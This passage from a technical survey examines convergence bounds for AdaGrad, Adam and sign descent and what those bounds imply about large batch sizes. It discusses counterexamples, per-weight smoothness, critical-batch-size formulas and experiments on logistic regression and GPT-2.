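Suppose a model has 10,000 weights. A hundred of them receive a gradient of size 1 at every step, and the other 9,900 do so once every 10,000 steps. If each weight can move within the same range, $D_2$ is $\sqrt{d}\,D_\infty = 100\,D_\infty$. AdaGrad's limit is then about $281\,D_\infty\sqrt T$ and SGD's about $1{,}005\,D_\infty\sqrt T$. Each rare weight adds a hundredth as much to AdaGrad's sum as a frequent one, so all 9,900 together add about as much as the 100 frequent weights. SGD's limit contains $D_2$, which grows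 with the total number of weights, however rarely they receive a gradient.

AdaGrad's advantage depends on the shape of the region as well as on sparsity. If the region is a ball, $D_2$ equals $D_\infty$, and SGD's limit drops to about $10\,D_\infty\sqrt T$, far below AdaGrad's.

### Why this guarantee cannot justify large batches

AdaGrad's limit depends on the size of the gradients, and Liu and colleagues explain why that makes it unsuitable for large batches. Enlarging the batch removes noise from the gradient but leaves the true gradient in place. For weight $i$, the squared batch gradient averages $G_i^2 + \sigma_i^2/B$, where $G_i$ is the typical size of the true gradient and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance for one example. With a fixed number of examples $N = BT$, the limit on the loss gap becomes

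$$\sqrt2\, D_\infty\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\frac{B\,G_i^2+\sigma_i^2}{N}}.$$

This never falls as $B$ grows. For the weight from the first section, with true gradient 0.1 and standard deviation 1, the square root of the numerator is 1.005 at a batch of one example, 1.41 at 100 and 10.05 at 10,000. So the guarantee hardly changes while noise dominates, then grows worse roughly in proportion to $\sqrt B$.

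The theorem's result is this pessimistic because the theorem covers losses with kinks, such as $|w|$. The gradient of $|w|$ has size 1 right up to the minimum, so even a noise-free optimiser needs many short steps to avoid overshooting, and a large batch leaves too few.

### Smooth losses separate noise from curvature

Theorems for smooth losses rule out kinks by assuming that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The constant $L$ is the smoothness constant. For SGD on a convex smooth loss, Liu and colleagues give a limit that, leaving out constant factors, is

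$$\frac{D_2\,\sigma}{\sqrt{BT}}+\frac{L D_2^2}{T} \;=\; \frac{D_2\,\sigma}{\sqrt N}+\frac{L D_2^2\,B}{N},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total gradient variance for one example. At fixed $N$, the noise term does not depend on the batch size, while the curvature term grows in proportion to it. If the curvature term is 1% of the noise term at 100 examples per batch, the two are equal at 10,000, and at 100,000 the curvature term is ten times as large. Batches of up to a few thousand examples then cost almost nothing in this bound and save many steps.

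The terms are equal at $B = \sigma\sqrt N/(L D_2)$, so the largest harmless batch grows as the square root of the number of examples. The experiments on critical batch size found exponents of 0.46 to 0.47 for Adam, close to the predicted 0.5. However, the formula covers SGD on convex losses, so it does not explain those measurements.

A theorem that favours adaptive methods at large batch would have to give them a smaller curvature term. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier smooth analyses of adaptive methods depended on the number of weights at least as badly as SGD's did. (Their own bound, which the next section covers, assumes a separate smoothness constant for each weight.)

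### How Adam can move the wrong way

Kingma and Ba's Adam paper also contained a regret proof, but Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found a mistake in it. The proof assumed that each weight's step size never increases. That is true of AdaGrad, whose sum of squared gradients can only grow, but Adam uses a running average of squared gradients, which can fall and make the steps longer.

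Their counterexample has a single weight $x$ between −1 and 1. The gradient repeats a three-step cycle of $C$, −1, −1. If $C$ is greater than 2, the gradients in each cycle add up to a positive number, so the best value of $x$ is −1. The table shows how far Adam moves $x$ at each step, in units of the learning rate, for $C = 3$ and no momentum, once the pattern has settled.

| Gradient | Movement with $\beta_2 = 0.1$ | Movement with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
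|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.05 | −1.57 |
| −1 | +0.76 | +0.52 |
| −1 | +0.97 | +0.52 |
| Whole cycle | +0.68 | −0.52 |

With $\beta_2 = 0.1$, Adam ends up at +1, the worst available point. The large gradient immediately raises the denominator, which cancels most of that gradient's effect, and the denominator has shrunk again by the time the small gradients arrive. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the denominator hardly changes and Adam moves in the right direction.

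Adam can still fail on some problems when $\beta_2$ is high. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed pair with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails, and that this can happen even when the gradients come in random order. The usual language-model settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, meet this condition. Their proposed fix, AMSGrad, bases its denominator on the largest running average of squared gradients so far, so the denominator never shrinks and cannot make the steps larger. AMSGrad's regret bound resembles AdaGrad's and depends on the size of the gradients, so it has the same weakness at large batch sizes.

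Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, removed the condition on $\beta_1$. They make Adam fail for every pair of constants, using the three-step cycle with $C$ just above 2. They extend the result to AdamW and Muon, and to random order for Adam. But the failure can be very mild. For $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, their formulas give the wrong direction only if $C$ lies between 2 and about 2.003, and the average loss at the worst point is then less than 0.002 above the best. Longer cycles with larger, rarer gradients can make the failure worse.

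A larger batch helps in these examples. If each batch contains one complete cycle, its average gradient is always $(C-2)/3$, which has the right sign. But no single batch size is safe for all problems. Heilman and Mohanty cite examples from Wang and Klabjan in which Adam diverges even with large batches.

### An error that shrinks with the batch

Zaheer, Reddi and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, studied the effect of batch size on smooth losses that need not be convex. Leaving out constants, their bound on the expected squared gradient has the form

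$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Training for more steps reduces only the first term. The second remains because each gradient affects both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's update, so the average update may not point along the true gradient. A larger batch reduces this error because its gradients vary less.

For a fixed number of examples $N$, the bound is $B/N + \sigma^2/B$. It is lowest when $B$ is proportional to $\sqrt N$, and it then falls as $1/\sqrt N$. In standard analyses, SGD achieves the same rate without a growing batch by using a lower learning rate for longer runs. In this theory, a large batch therefore makes up for a weakness of Adam but does not give it a faster rate than SGD.

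The paper was published at NeurIPS, where one reviewer noted that the proof for Adam covers only $\beta_1 = 0$. Another found the phrase "increasing batch size" ambiguous, since the results use a large but fixed batch. These results don't show that raising the batch size during a run helps.

### Bounds that grow with the number of weights

Défossez, Bottou and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad*, proved that both methods can bring the gradient arbitrarily close to zero on smooth, nonconvex losses. They assume that no entry of any batch gradient exceeds a constant $R$. For AdaGrad without momentum, the expected squared gradient is at most

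$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\left[\frac{2R\,(F_0-F_*)}{\eta} + \left(4dR^2+\eta\, dRL\right)\ln\!\left(1+\frac{TR^2}{\epsilon}\right)\right],$$

where $F_0$ is the initial loss and $F_*$ a lower limit on the loss. Adam attains the same rate if the learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and $\beta_2 = 1-1/T$. With those settings it averages squared gradients over roughly the whole run, much as AdaGrad does.

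The batch size does not appear in this bound because $R$ limits the whole gradient, not only its noise. For a fixed number of examples, the guarantee again worsens as the batch grows. The factor $d$ arises because the proof adds up an error for each weight. Défossez and colleagues point out that a variant of AdaGrad with one shared step size avoids this factor, so in this analysis separate step sizes only weaken the guarantee.

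The theorem's bound is also best at settings far from those used in practice. For a run of 450,000 steps, like K2-Horizon's largest, the best setting of $\beta_2 = 1-1/T$ is about 0.999998. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, one part of Adam's bound never falls below about $72\,dR^2$, however long the run. The assumption about $R$ already implies that the squared gradient is at most $dR^2$, so the theorem adds nothing at these settings. Raising $\beta_1$ always worsens the bound, although momentum helps in real training, a contradiction that Défossez and colleagues acknowledge. They did reduce the penalty from a factor of $(1-\beta_1)^{-5}$ in earlier work on Adam to $(1-\beta_1)^{-1}$, or from 100,000 to 10 at $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

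### The boundary between divergence and convergence

To build their counterexamples, Reddi and colleagues fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ first and then constructed a problem on which Adam fails with those values. Developers instead start with a model and dataset and tune the constants for them, and *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Yushun Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case.

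They divide a fixed dataset into $n$ batches, so a larger batch size means a smaller $n$. They assume smooth batch losses and allow the gradient noise to grow with the true gradient. Unlike Défossez and colleagues, they don't assume bounded gradients, which would exclude the most dramatic failures in advance. If Adam reshuffles the batches on every pass, their convergence theorem requires $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and

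$$\beta_2 \ge 1 - c\,\frac{1-\beta_1^{\,n}}{n^{5.5}},$$

where $c$ is a constant no larger than 1. The gradient then approaches zero at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt T$, apart from an error that shrinks as $\beta_2$ approaches 1. This error vanishes if all batch gradients are zero wherever the full gradient is zero.

The proof relies on Adam's denominator, $\sqrt{v}$, changing slowly. With $\beta_2$ close to 1, a single batch barely affects $\sqrt{v}$, so the average update stays close to a rescaled version of the true gradient. Adam can diverge when $\beta_2$ is low. In the paper's example, one batch has a gradient of $nx$ and each of the other $n-1$ batches has a gradient of $-x$. The average gradient is $x/n$ and the minimum is at 0, but for a range of low values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, Adam drives $x$ towards infinity. This range expands as $n$ grows.

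So for a given class of problems, a boundary lies between the two regions, and both regions shift with the batch size. A larger batch makes lower values of $\beta_2$ safe. The exact position of the boundary is unknown because the convergence condition is sufficient but not necessary. In tests of 2,500 combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on two small image datasets, low values of both raised the training error by a factor of about 1.4. On real data, a poor choice may therefore worsen the loss without causing outright divergence.

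### What this means for a $\beta_2$ of 0.95

Practice agrees with the direction of the theory. Yushun Zhang and colleagues reproduce the settings that the 2024 study of critical batch size used for its 1.2-billion-parameter model. The best $\beta_2$ was 0.999 at 64 and 128 sequences per batch, 0.99 at 512 and 1,024, and 0.95 at every size from 2,048 to 16,384. Each sequence had 512 tokens, so 0.95 was best from about 1 million tokens per batch upwards.

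The theorem does not cover this choice. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it requires a $\beta_2$ of at least 0.995 even if the dataset consists of only two batches, and it can cover 0.95 only if one batch holds the whole dataset. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on about 450,000 batches. If those batches are taken as the dataset, $1-\beta_2$ would have to be below $10^{-31}$, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to distinguish $\beta_2$ from 1. The theory also exaggerates the effect of batch size. Doubling the batch multiplies the permitted $1-\beta_2$ by about 45, while the half-life rule from the section on Adam's constants roughly doubles it.

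The divergence result is equally far from large-batch pretraining. In the mildest version of the counterexample, the squared batch gradient averages roughly $n$ times the squared full gradient, so with 450,000 batches the factor is about 450,000. When the batch size equals the gradient noise scale, the factor is only 2. A large batch therefore keeps training well away from the known failures, but this argument relies on measured noise and does not prove convergence at 0.95.

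The theory also does not imply that developers should raise $\beta_2$ as far as possible. In the version of the theorem for batches drawn with replacement, the first part of the bound contains the factor $1/(1-\beta_2)$, which rises from 20 at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ to 1,000 at 0.999. Yushun Zhang and colleagues also cite reports that 0.999 can do worse than 0.95 when training already converges at 0.95. They leave open which value above the boundary is best.

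### Deriving a critical batch size from a bound

Some researchers use convergence bounds to calculate how large a batch should be. Iiduka (2021), in *Minimization of Stochastic First-order Oracle Complexity of Adaptive Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, defines the critical batch size as the one that minimises the total number of single-example gradients. That total is $BT$, the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. Iiduka (2022), in *Critical Bach Size Minimizes Stochastic First-Order Oracle Complexity of Deep Learning Optimizer*, applies the idea to SGD, momentum and a version of Adam whose squared-gradient average never decreases. For each, a measure of the remaining error is at most

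$$\frac{C_1}{T}+\frac{C_2}{B}+C_3.$$

Setting this equal to a target $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{C_1 B}{(\varepsilon-C_3)B-C_2}, \qquad BT = \frac{C_1B^2}{(\varepsilon-C_3)B-C_2}.$$

The total $BT$ is lowest at

$$B^* = \frac{2C_2}{\varepsilon-C_3}.$$

The bound never reaches the target if the batch is smaller than half this size, because $C_2/B$ is too large. Far above this size, increasing the batch hardly reduces the number of steps, so the number of gradients grows roughly in proportion to the batch.

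This $B^*$ corresponds to the optimal batch size in the section on critical batch size, since it minimises the data needed, regardless of training time. It exists only because the learning rate is fixed. For SGD, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are both proportional to the learning rate, so a lower rate would let a smaller batch reach the same target.

The derivation has a more serious problem for Adam. Its formula needs an error target above $C_3$, which any weights allowed by the assumptions would meet before training starts. The error measure is the average product of the gradient and the displacement from a reference point, so it cannot exceed $GD$ if gradients have length at most $G$ and the displacement is at most $D$. But Adam's $C_3$ includes a term that is always larger than $2GD$, as does the constant for SGD with momentum.

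Iiduka's numerical estimates avoid this by dropping $C_3$, which turns the formula into a lower limit on $B^*$. For Adam on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the estimate is about 1,010 images and the measured value is 2,048. For Adam on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the estimate is about 2,380 and the measured value is 1,024. Both estimates are within a factor of 2.4 of the measured values, but they rank the two tasks in the wrong order.

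The near agreement also depends on questionable inputs. The formula uses the number of weights, but Iiduka substituted the number of values in an input image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 784 for MNIST. The networks have about 270,000 and 11 million weights, respectively, and using those numbers lowers the estimates to about 107 and 20. Iiduka also assumed that the gradient variance and the target were both 0.01, and doubling the target alone would divide the estimates by four.

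In the same experiments, the measured optimal batch size on CIFAR-10 was only 4 images for SGD and 8 for momentum. But all three optimisers used a learning rate of 0.001, which is probably too low for SGD at larger batch sizes, so the comparison is weak evidence of how SGD would respond to batch size if it were well tuned.

Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, make the more modest claim that their formula can predict only how the critical batch size changes with momentum and weight decay. They say it cannot predict the critical batch size itself, because it contains unknown quantities such as the gradient variance. For a weight decay of 0.5, the formula predicts a fourfold increase over no weight decay, and on CIFAR-10 the measured value rose from 1,024 to 4,096 images. The experiment tried only batch sizes that were powers of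 two, so the true ratio could differ noticeably from four. At the weight decay of 0.1 that is common for language models, the predicted increase is about 23%, too small to detect with batch sizes spaced that far apart.

These formulas also imply that a lower target requires a larger batch, which matches the observed growth of the critical batch size during training. They are much less useful for choosing a specific batch size.

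### Safe under conditions, but not faster

None of these theorems proves that Adam converges faster than SGD. Yushun Zhang and colleagues describe their rate for Adam as comparable to SGD's under the same condition. Iiduka remarks that SGD seems to have the better upper bound at a fixed small learning rate. The proofs show that Adam converges under certain conditions, which seldom include the settings that language-model developers use.

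The usual smoothness assumption makes an advantage for Adam hard to prove. It bounds curvature with a single constant $L$, which must be large enough for the most sharply curved direction. A loss with a few sharply curved directions can therefore have the same $L$ as one that is sharply curved in all of them. Adam's separate step sizes can only help with differences between weights, which $L$ does not describe.

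## Theorems that give adaptive methods an advantage at large batch

The theorems that favour adaptive methods replace the single smoothness constant $L$ with a separate constant for each weight. *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) did this for sign descent, and later papers extended it to AdaGrad and to Adam without momentum. Under these assumptions, an adaptive method can have a far better guarantee than SGD, and its advantage can grow with the batch size.

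### A smoothness constant for every weight

Let $F$ be the loss over all the data and $G$ its gradient. Anisotropic smoothness means that for any two settings of the weights, $w$ and $w'$,

$$\left|F(w') - F(w) - G(w)^\top (w'-w)\right| \le \tfrac12\sum_i L_i\,(w'_i-w_i)^2.$$

The constant $L_i$ bounds the curvature along weight $i$. For the earlier loss $\tfrac12 a^2+\tfrac12(0.001)\,b^2$, the constants are 1 and 0.001, whereas the usual assumption would use 1 for both weights. The noise also has a separate bound for each weight. The gradient of weight $i$ has variance at most $\sigma_i^2$ for one example, and so at most $\sigma_i^2/B$ for a batch of $B$ independent examples.

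The theorems depend on the sum of the constants, $L_{\text{sum}}$, and the largest one, $L_{\max}$. $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ is the sum of the $\sigma_i$, and $\sigma_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With $d$ weights, $L_{\text{sum}}$ lies between $L_{\max}$ and $d\,L_{\max}$. Adaptive methods benefit when $L_{\text{sum}}$ is close to the lower end of this range.

Uneven curvature makes $L_{\text{sum}}$ small only if it lines up with individual weights. The loss $\tfrac12(a+b)^2$, for example, curves in only one direction, but that direction runs diagonally between the two weight axes. The smallest constants that satisfy the assumption are $L_a=L_b=2$, so $L_{\text{sum}}$ is $d\,L_{\max}$, as large as it can be.

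### Why the sign-descent theorem needs a large batch

If every sign is right, a step of sign descent with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by at least $\eta\|G\|_1 - \tfrac12\eta^2L_{\text{sum}}$. A wrong sign for weight $i$ reduces this guaranteed decrease by $2\eta|G_i|$. The sign can only be wrong if the noise is larger than $|G_i|$, which happens with probability at most $\sigma_i/(\sqrt B\,|G_i|)$. Multiplying the reduction by this probability cancels $|G_i|$, so the expected reduction from wrong signs is at most $2\eta\sigma_i/\sqrt B$ per weight.

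The total decrease over $T$ steps cannot exceed $\Delta$, the gap between the initial loss and its lower limit. Adding up the steps and choosing $\eta = 1/\sqrt{L_{\text{sum}}T}$ gives a limit on the average gradient:

$$\text{average of } \|G\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{L_{\text{sum}}}{T}}\left(\Delta+\tfrac12\right)+\frac{2\sigma_{\text{sum}}}{\sqrt B}.$$

The noise term shrinks only with a larger batch, not with more steps or a lower learning rate, so Bernstein and colleagues set the batch size equal to the number of steps. For a fixed number of examples $N$, both equal $\sqrt N$. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on about 1.84 billion sequences, so the rule would give 42,900 steps of 42,900 sequences each. That is about 350 million tokens per batch, ten times what its developers used.

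The condition is less strict if the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The sign is then right more often than not at any batch size, as in the erf formula for bell-shaped noise. Bernstein and colleagues note that this would extend the guarantee to small batches, which they used in their experiments.

Whether sign descent or SGD has the better guarantee depends on how evenly the gradient, the noise and the curvature are spread over the weights. Sign descent does well when the gradient is spread widely and the noise is concentrated in a few weights, because those weights would dominate SGD's steps. On a ResNet-20 image classifier, both gradient and noise were widely spread, which is consistent with sign descent being about as fast as SGD there. Bernstein and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the curvature comparison, because SGD benefits from concentrated curvature too,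 but its standard bound contains only $L_{\max}$ and doesn't show this.

### Losses on which sign descent fails

*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives simple problems that sign descent cannot solve. In one, the loss is $x/4$ for a single weight $x$ between −1 and 1. The gradient from one example is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Its average is 1/4, so $x$ should fall. With one example per batch, sign descent raises $x$ three times out of four, and the loss increases on average. SGD lowers $x$ on average because the rare large gradient produces a larger step.

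A batch of three examples is enough to give the batch gradient the right sign more than half the time (58%), because one gradient of 4 outweighs two of −1. With 100 examples, the sign is right about 85% of the time.

Another problem has two weights and two training examples, and its loss is smooth:

$$F(x) = (a_1^\top x)^2+(a_2^\top x)^2,\qquad a_1=(1+\epsilon,\,-1+\epsilon),\quad a_2=(-1+\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon),$$

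with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Starting from $(1,1)$, every single-example gradient has one positive and one negative entry. Sign descent therefore raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum of the weights stays at 2 forever, and sign descent never reaches the minimum at $(0,0)$, whatever learning rates it uses. If the batch contains both examples, the first gradient has two equal positive entries, and sign descent heads straight for the minimum.

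A large batch doesn't help sign descent if the loss has kinks. On $\epsilon|x_1+x_2|+|x_1-x_2|$, it gets stuck from the same starting point even with the full gradient. The theorem for sign descent therefore needs both of its main conditions, a smooth loss and some control of the noise.

Karimireddy and colleagues fix signSGD by adding error feedback, which stores the part of each gradient lost by taking the sign and adds it to the next step. They prove that the corrected method converges at the same rate as SGD. It therefore doesn't need a large batch, but the proof doesn't show an advantage over SGD.

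### AdaGrad's bound beside SGD's

Liu and colleagues applied the same assumptions to AdaGrad. For a convex loss, they limit the gap between the average loss during training and the lowest possible loss. As in the previous section, $D_\infty$ and $D_2$ describe the size of the region in which the weights must stay. For a fixed number of examples $N=BT$, the bounds have these terms, apart from constant factors:

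| | Noise term | Curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad | $D_\infty\,\sigma_{\text{sum}}/\sqrt N$ | $L_{\text{sum}}\,D_\infty^2\,B/N$ |
| SGD | $D_2\,\sigma_2/\sqrt N$ | $L_{\max}\,D_2^2\,B/N$ |

AdaGrad's bound now separates noise from curvature as SGD's does, and only the curvature term grows with the batch size.

If a model has 1,000 weights, each ranging from 0 to 1, then $D_\infty$ is 1 and $D_2$ is $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$. If one weight has curvature and noise of 1 and the other 999 have 0.001 for both, then $L_{\text{sum}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ are each about 2, while $L_{\max}$ and $\sigma_2$ are about 1. AdaGrad's noise term is then about 16 times smaller than SGD's (2 against 31.6), and its curvature term is about 500 times smaller (2 against 1,000).

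With 100 million training examples, the bounds on the loss gap are:

| Batch size, examples | Steps | AdaGrad | SGD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 0.00020 | 0.0032 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.00020 | 0.0042 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.00022 | 0.013 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.00040 | 0.10 | 258 |

SGD's curvature term overtakes its noise term at about 316 examples per batch, while AdaGrad's does so at 10,000. In this example, AdaGrad can therefore use a batch about 32 times as large before the curvature term dominates its guarantee. In the case most favourable to AdaGrad, the two methods' noise terms differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and their curvature terms by a factor of $d$. Liu and colleagues cautiously suggest that this might help explain why adaptive methods gain more from large batches.

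The example favours AdaGrad. The constant factors in the two proofs reduce the 500-fold difference between the curvature terms to about 125-fold. AdaGrad also loses its advantage if the region is a ball, as it did under the older bound. For a ball of diameter 1, both of SGD's terms are half as large as AdaGrad's.

### How smoothness improves the AdaGrad proof

The proof starts from the classic AdaGrad analysis, in which the average loss gap $A$ is at most a constant times

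$$\frac{D_\infty}{T}\sum_i\left(\sqrt{\sum_t G_{t,i}^2}+\sqrt{\sum_t n_{t,i}^2}\right),$$

where $n_{t,i}$ is the gradient noise for weight $i$ at step $t$. Averaging over $B$ examples shrinks the noise, so the part with $n_{t,i}$ becomes $D_\infty\sigma_{\text{sum}}/\sqrt{BT}$.

In the older analysis, the true gradient could stay large until the very end. On a smooth convex loss it has to shrink as the loss approaches its minimum $F_*$, because

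$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{L_i}\le 2\,(F-F_*).$$

Combining this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the part with $G_{t,i}$ to $D_\infty\sqrt{2L_{\text{sum}}A/T}$. The loss gap $A$ now appears on both sides:

$$A \;\lesssim\; D_\infty\sqrt{\frac{2L_{\text{sum}}A}{T}}+\frac{D_\infty\sigma_{\text{sum}}}{\sqrt{BT}}.$$

Solving for $A$ turns the square root into the term $L_{\text{sum}}D_\infty^2/T$. Because this term falls as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, taking fewer steps does little harm until this term grows as large as the noise term.

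### Tests on logistic regression and GPT-2

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on logistic regression, which is convex. On the rcv1.binary dataset, which has tens of thousands of mostly zero features, raising the batch size from 1 to 1,024 examples with the number of passes over the data fixed increased SGD's remaining loss gap from 0.048 to 0.50, but AdaGrad's only from 0.010 to 0.020.

They also estimated the constants, which allows a rough check of the theory's numbers. For rcv1.binary, the curvature terms differ by a factor of about 880, but the measured loss gaps at 1,024 examples differed by a factor of 25. For the smaller dataset a4a, the curvature terms differ by a factor of 5 and the loss gaps by a factor of 17. The bounds correctly predict which method does better, but not by how much. The estimates of $L_{\text{sum}}$ appear to be sums of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Those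 sums are the smallest values $L_{\text{sum}}$ could take, so the true curvature factors may be lower.

For a nonconvex test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Each run made three passes over the data, and they tuned the learning rate in powers of ten. The table shows the training losses.

| Batch size, examples | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
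| SGD | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.36 | 2.45 | 2.57 |
| AdaGrad | 2.14 | 2.12 | 2.11 | 2.12 | 2.14 | 2.20 |

SGD gets worse with every increase in batch size, while AdaGrad hardly changes up to 512 examples. The gap between them grows from 0.06 to 0.37. The coarse learning-rate grid could explain a gap of 0.06, but probably not one of 0.37. The pattern is consistent with the theory, but also with most other explanations for SGD's trouble with large batches. The experiment also fine-tunes a trained model, which is an easier problem than pretraining one.

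### Nonconvex losses and the choice of norm

For losses that need not be convex, Liu and colleagues limit the size of the gradient. Without constants and logarithms, their bound for AdaGrad is

$$\left(\mathbb E\,\|G\|_1\right)^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt{L_{\text{sum}}\Delta}\;\sigma_{\text{sum}}}{\sqrt{BT}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{sum}}^2}{B\sqrt T}+\frac{L_{\text{sum}}\Delta}{T},$$

and the standard bound for SGD is

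$$\mathbb E\,\|G\|_2^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt{L_{\max}\Delta}\;\sigma_2}{\sqrt{BT}}+\frac{L_{\max}\Delta}{T}.$$

SGD has no counterpart to the term $\sigma_{\text{sum}}^2/(B\sqrt T)$. The term has the same cause as the $\sigma^2/B$ error in the bound for Adam by Zaheer and colleagues, and at a fixed number of examples it shrinks as the batch grows. It is no larger than the other noise term once

$$B \ge \frac{\sigma_{\text{sum}}^2}{L_{\text{sum}}\Delta}.$$

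In the case with 1,000 weights and $\Delta=1$, two examples are enough. Many more are needed if the noise is spread evenly across the weights, because $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ then grows in proportion to the number of weights.

The two bounds also use different norms of the gradient. AdaGrad's is on $\|G\|_1^2$ and SGD's is on $\|G\|_2^2$, so the example's curvature terms, $2/T$ for AdaGrad and $1/T$ for SGD, cannot be compared directly. In the example, $\|G\|_1^2$ can be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 times $\|G\|_2^2$. When both guarantees are put in the same norm, AdaGrad's is 500 times tighter if all entries of the gradient are equally large, but SGD's is twice as tight if only one entry is nonzero.

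### A lower limit for SGD

Comparing upper bounds cannot prove that SGD is slower, since a better analysis might lower SGD's bound. Jiang, Maladkar and Mokhtari (2024), in *Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Gradient Methods under Refined Smoothness and Noise Assumptions*, partly addressed this problem by proving a lower bound on the number of steps SGD needs.

They first show that adaptive methods can't have a much better worst-case guarantee than gradient descent when convergence is measured in the usual $\ell_2$ norm. Without noise, gradient descent needs at most $2L_{\max}\Delta/\epsilon^2$ steps to bring $\|G\|_2$ down to $\epsilon$. No deterministic method that uses only gradients can guarantee this in fewer than half as many steps, even when each weight has its own smoothness constant. The worst case is a loss that varies only along the most sharply curved weight, so the other weights'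 smoothness constants don't affect the bound.

They therefore measure the gradient by $\|G\|_1$, which counts every weight. If $B$ examples divide each variance by $B$, the numbers of steps needed to bring $\|G\|_1$ down to $\epsilon$, apart from constants and logarithms, are:

| | Curvature | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad, at most | $L_{\text{sum}}\Delta/\epsilon^2$ | $\sigma_{\text{sum}}^2L_{\text{sum}}\Delta/(B\epsilon^4)+\sigma_{\text{sum}}^4/(B^2\epsilon^4)$ |
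| SGD in the worst case, at least | $d\,L_{\max}\Delta/\epsilon^2$ | $d\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\sqrt{L_i}\right)^2\Delta/(B\epsilon^4)$ |

In the example, SGD's curvature term is again 500 times AdaGrad's. If the noise is small enough that $\sigma_{\text{sum}}^4$ is negligible, SGD's noise term is about 130 times AdaGrad's. A large batch removes the noise terms and leaves the curvature terms. AdaGrad's curvature term is never larger than SGD's, apart from constants and logarithms, and can be up to $d$ times smaller.

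The proof uses a loss with a separate one-dimensional part for each of the $d$ weights. If the learning rate exceeds $2/L_{\max}$, SGD makes no progress on the most sharply curved weight. At lower learning rates, SGD moves too slowly on all the others, and their gradients add up in $\|G\|_1$. AdaGrad is faster on this loss because the loss meets the assumptions of AdaGrad's upper bound.

Jiang and colleagues answer the objection to comparing upper bounds, but only for the worst case of SGD with a constant learning rate and no momentum. Like Reddi and colleagues in their counterexamples for Adam, they fix the settings first and then construct a loss on which the optimiser does badly. This is the reverse of tuning, which means choosing settings to suit a given loss.

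### Rotating the weights

Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, brought the theory closer to Adam and devised a test of whether the alignment of curvature with individual weights matters. They measure smoothness in the norm that suits sign descent: the gradient's total change, adding up all entries, is at most $H$ times the largest change in any weight. Without noise, sign descent then brings $\|G\|_1$ down to

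$$\sqrt{\frac{2H\Delta}{T}}.$$

For Adam without momentum, they prove a similar result with a slightly larger constant, which they estimate by summing the absolute values of the Hessian's entries. Noise adds terms that fall more slowly with $T$, so the favourable constant makes little difference unless the noise is small, as it is at large batch.

They compare Adam with AdaSGD, a version of Adam that uses one denominator for all weights. AdaSGD's constant is $d$ times the largest curvature in any direction, so Adam has the better guarantee if the sum of absolute Hessian entries is less than this.

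A rotation replaces the weights with linear combinations of them. It leaves the largest curvature and the achievable losses unchanged, and SGD and AdaSGD follow the same path, rotated. Adam can follow a very different path, because curvature that was concentrated in a few weights now involves all of them.

Xie and colleagues applied increasingly strong rotations to a quadratic loss with 1,000 weights and a largest curvature of 1. They tuned the learning rate for each setting and recorded the loss after 100 steps.

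| Method | Sum of absolute Hessian entries divided by $d$ | Loss with $\beta_1=\beta_2=0$ | Loss with $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSGD | 0.012 | 0.00887 | 0.00405 |
| Adam, no rotation | 0.012 | 0.00022 | 0.00002 |
| Adam, weakest rotation | 0.083 | 0.00314 | 0.00066 |
| Adam, stronger rotation | 0.507 | 0.00567 | 0.00134 |
| Adam, stronger still | 1.237 | 0.00751 | 0.00183 |
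| Adam, strongest rotation | 2.599 | 0.00978 | 0.00254 |

Adam's loss rises with the sum, as the theory predicts. The theory is less accurate in predicting that AdaSGD overtakes Adam at a sum of 1. Without averaging, Adam is still ahead at 1.237 and falls behind only at 2.599. With the usual averaging, it stays ahead throughout.

They then trained GPT-2 with 124 million weights on OpenWebText, using 245,760 tokens per batch for 100,000 steps. Adam on the rotated weights was much slower than ordinary Adam and slower even than AdaSGD. A higher learning rate helped only ordinary Adam. Properties that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as the largest curvature, the set of all curvatures or the total noise, therefore cannot fully explain Adam's advantage.

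### The crossover model

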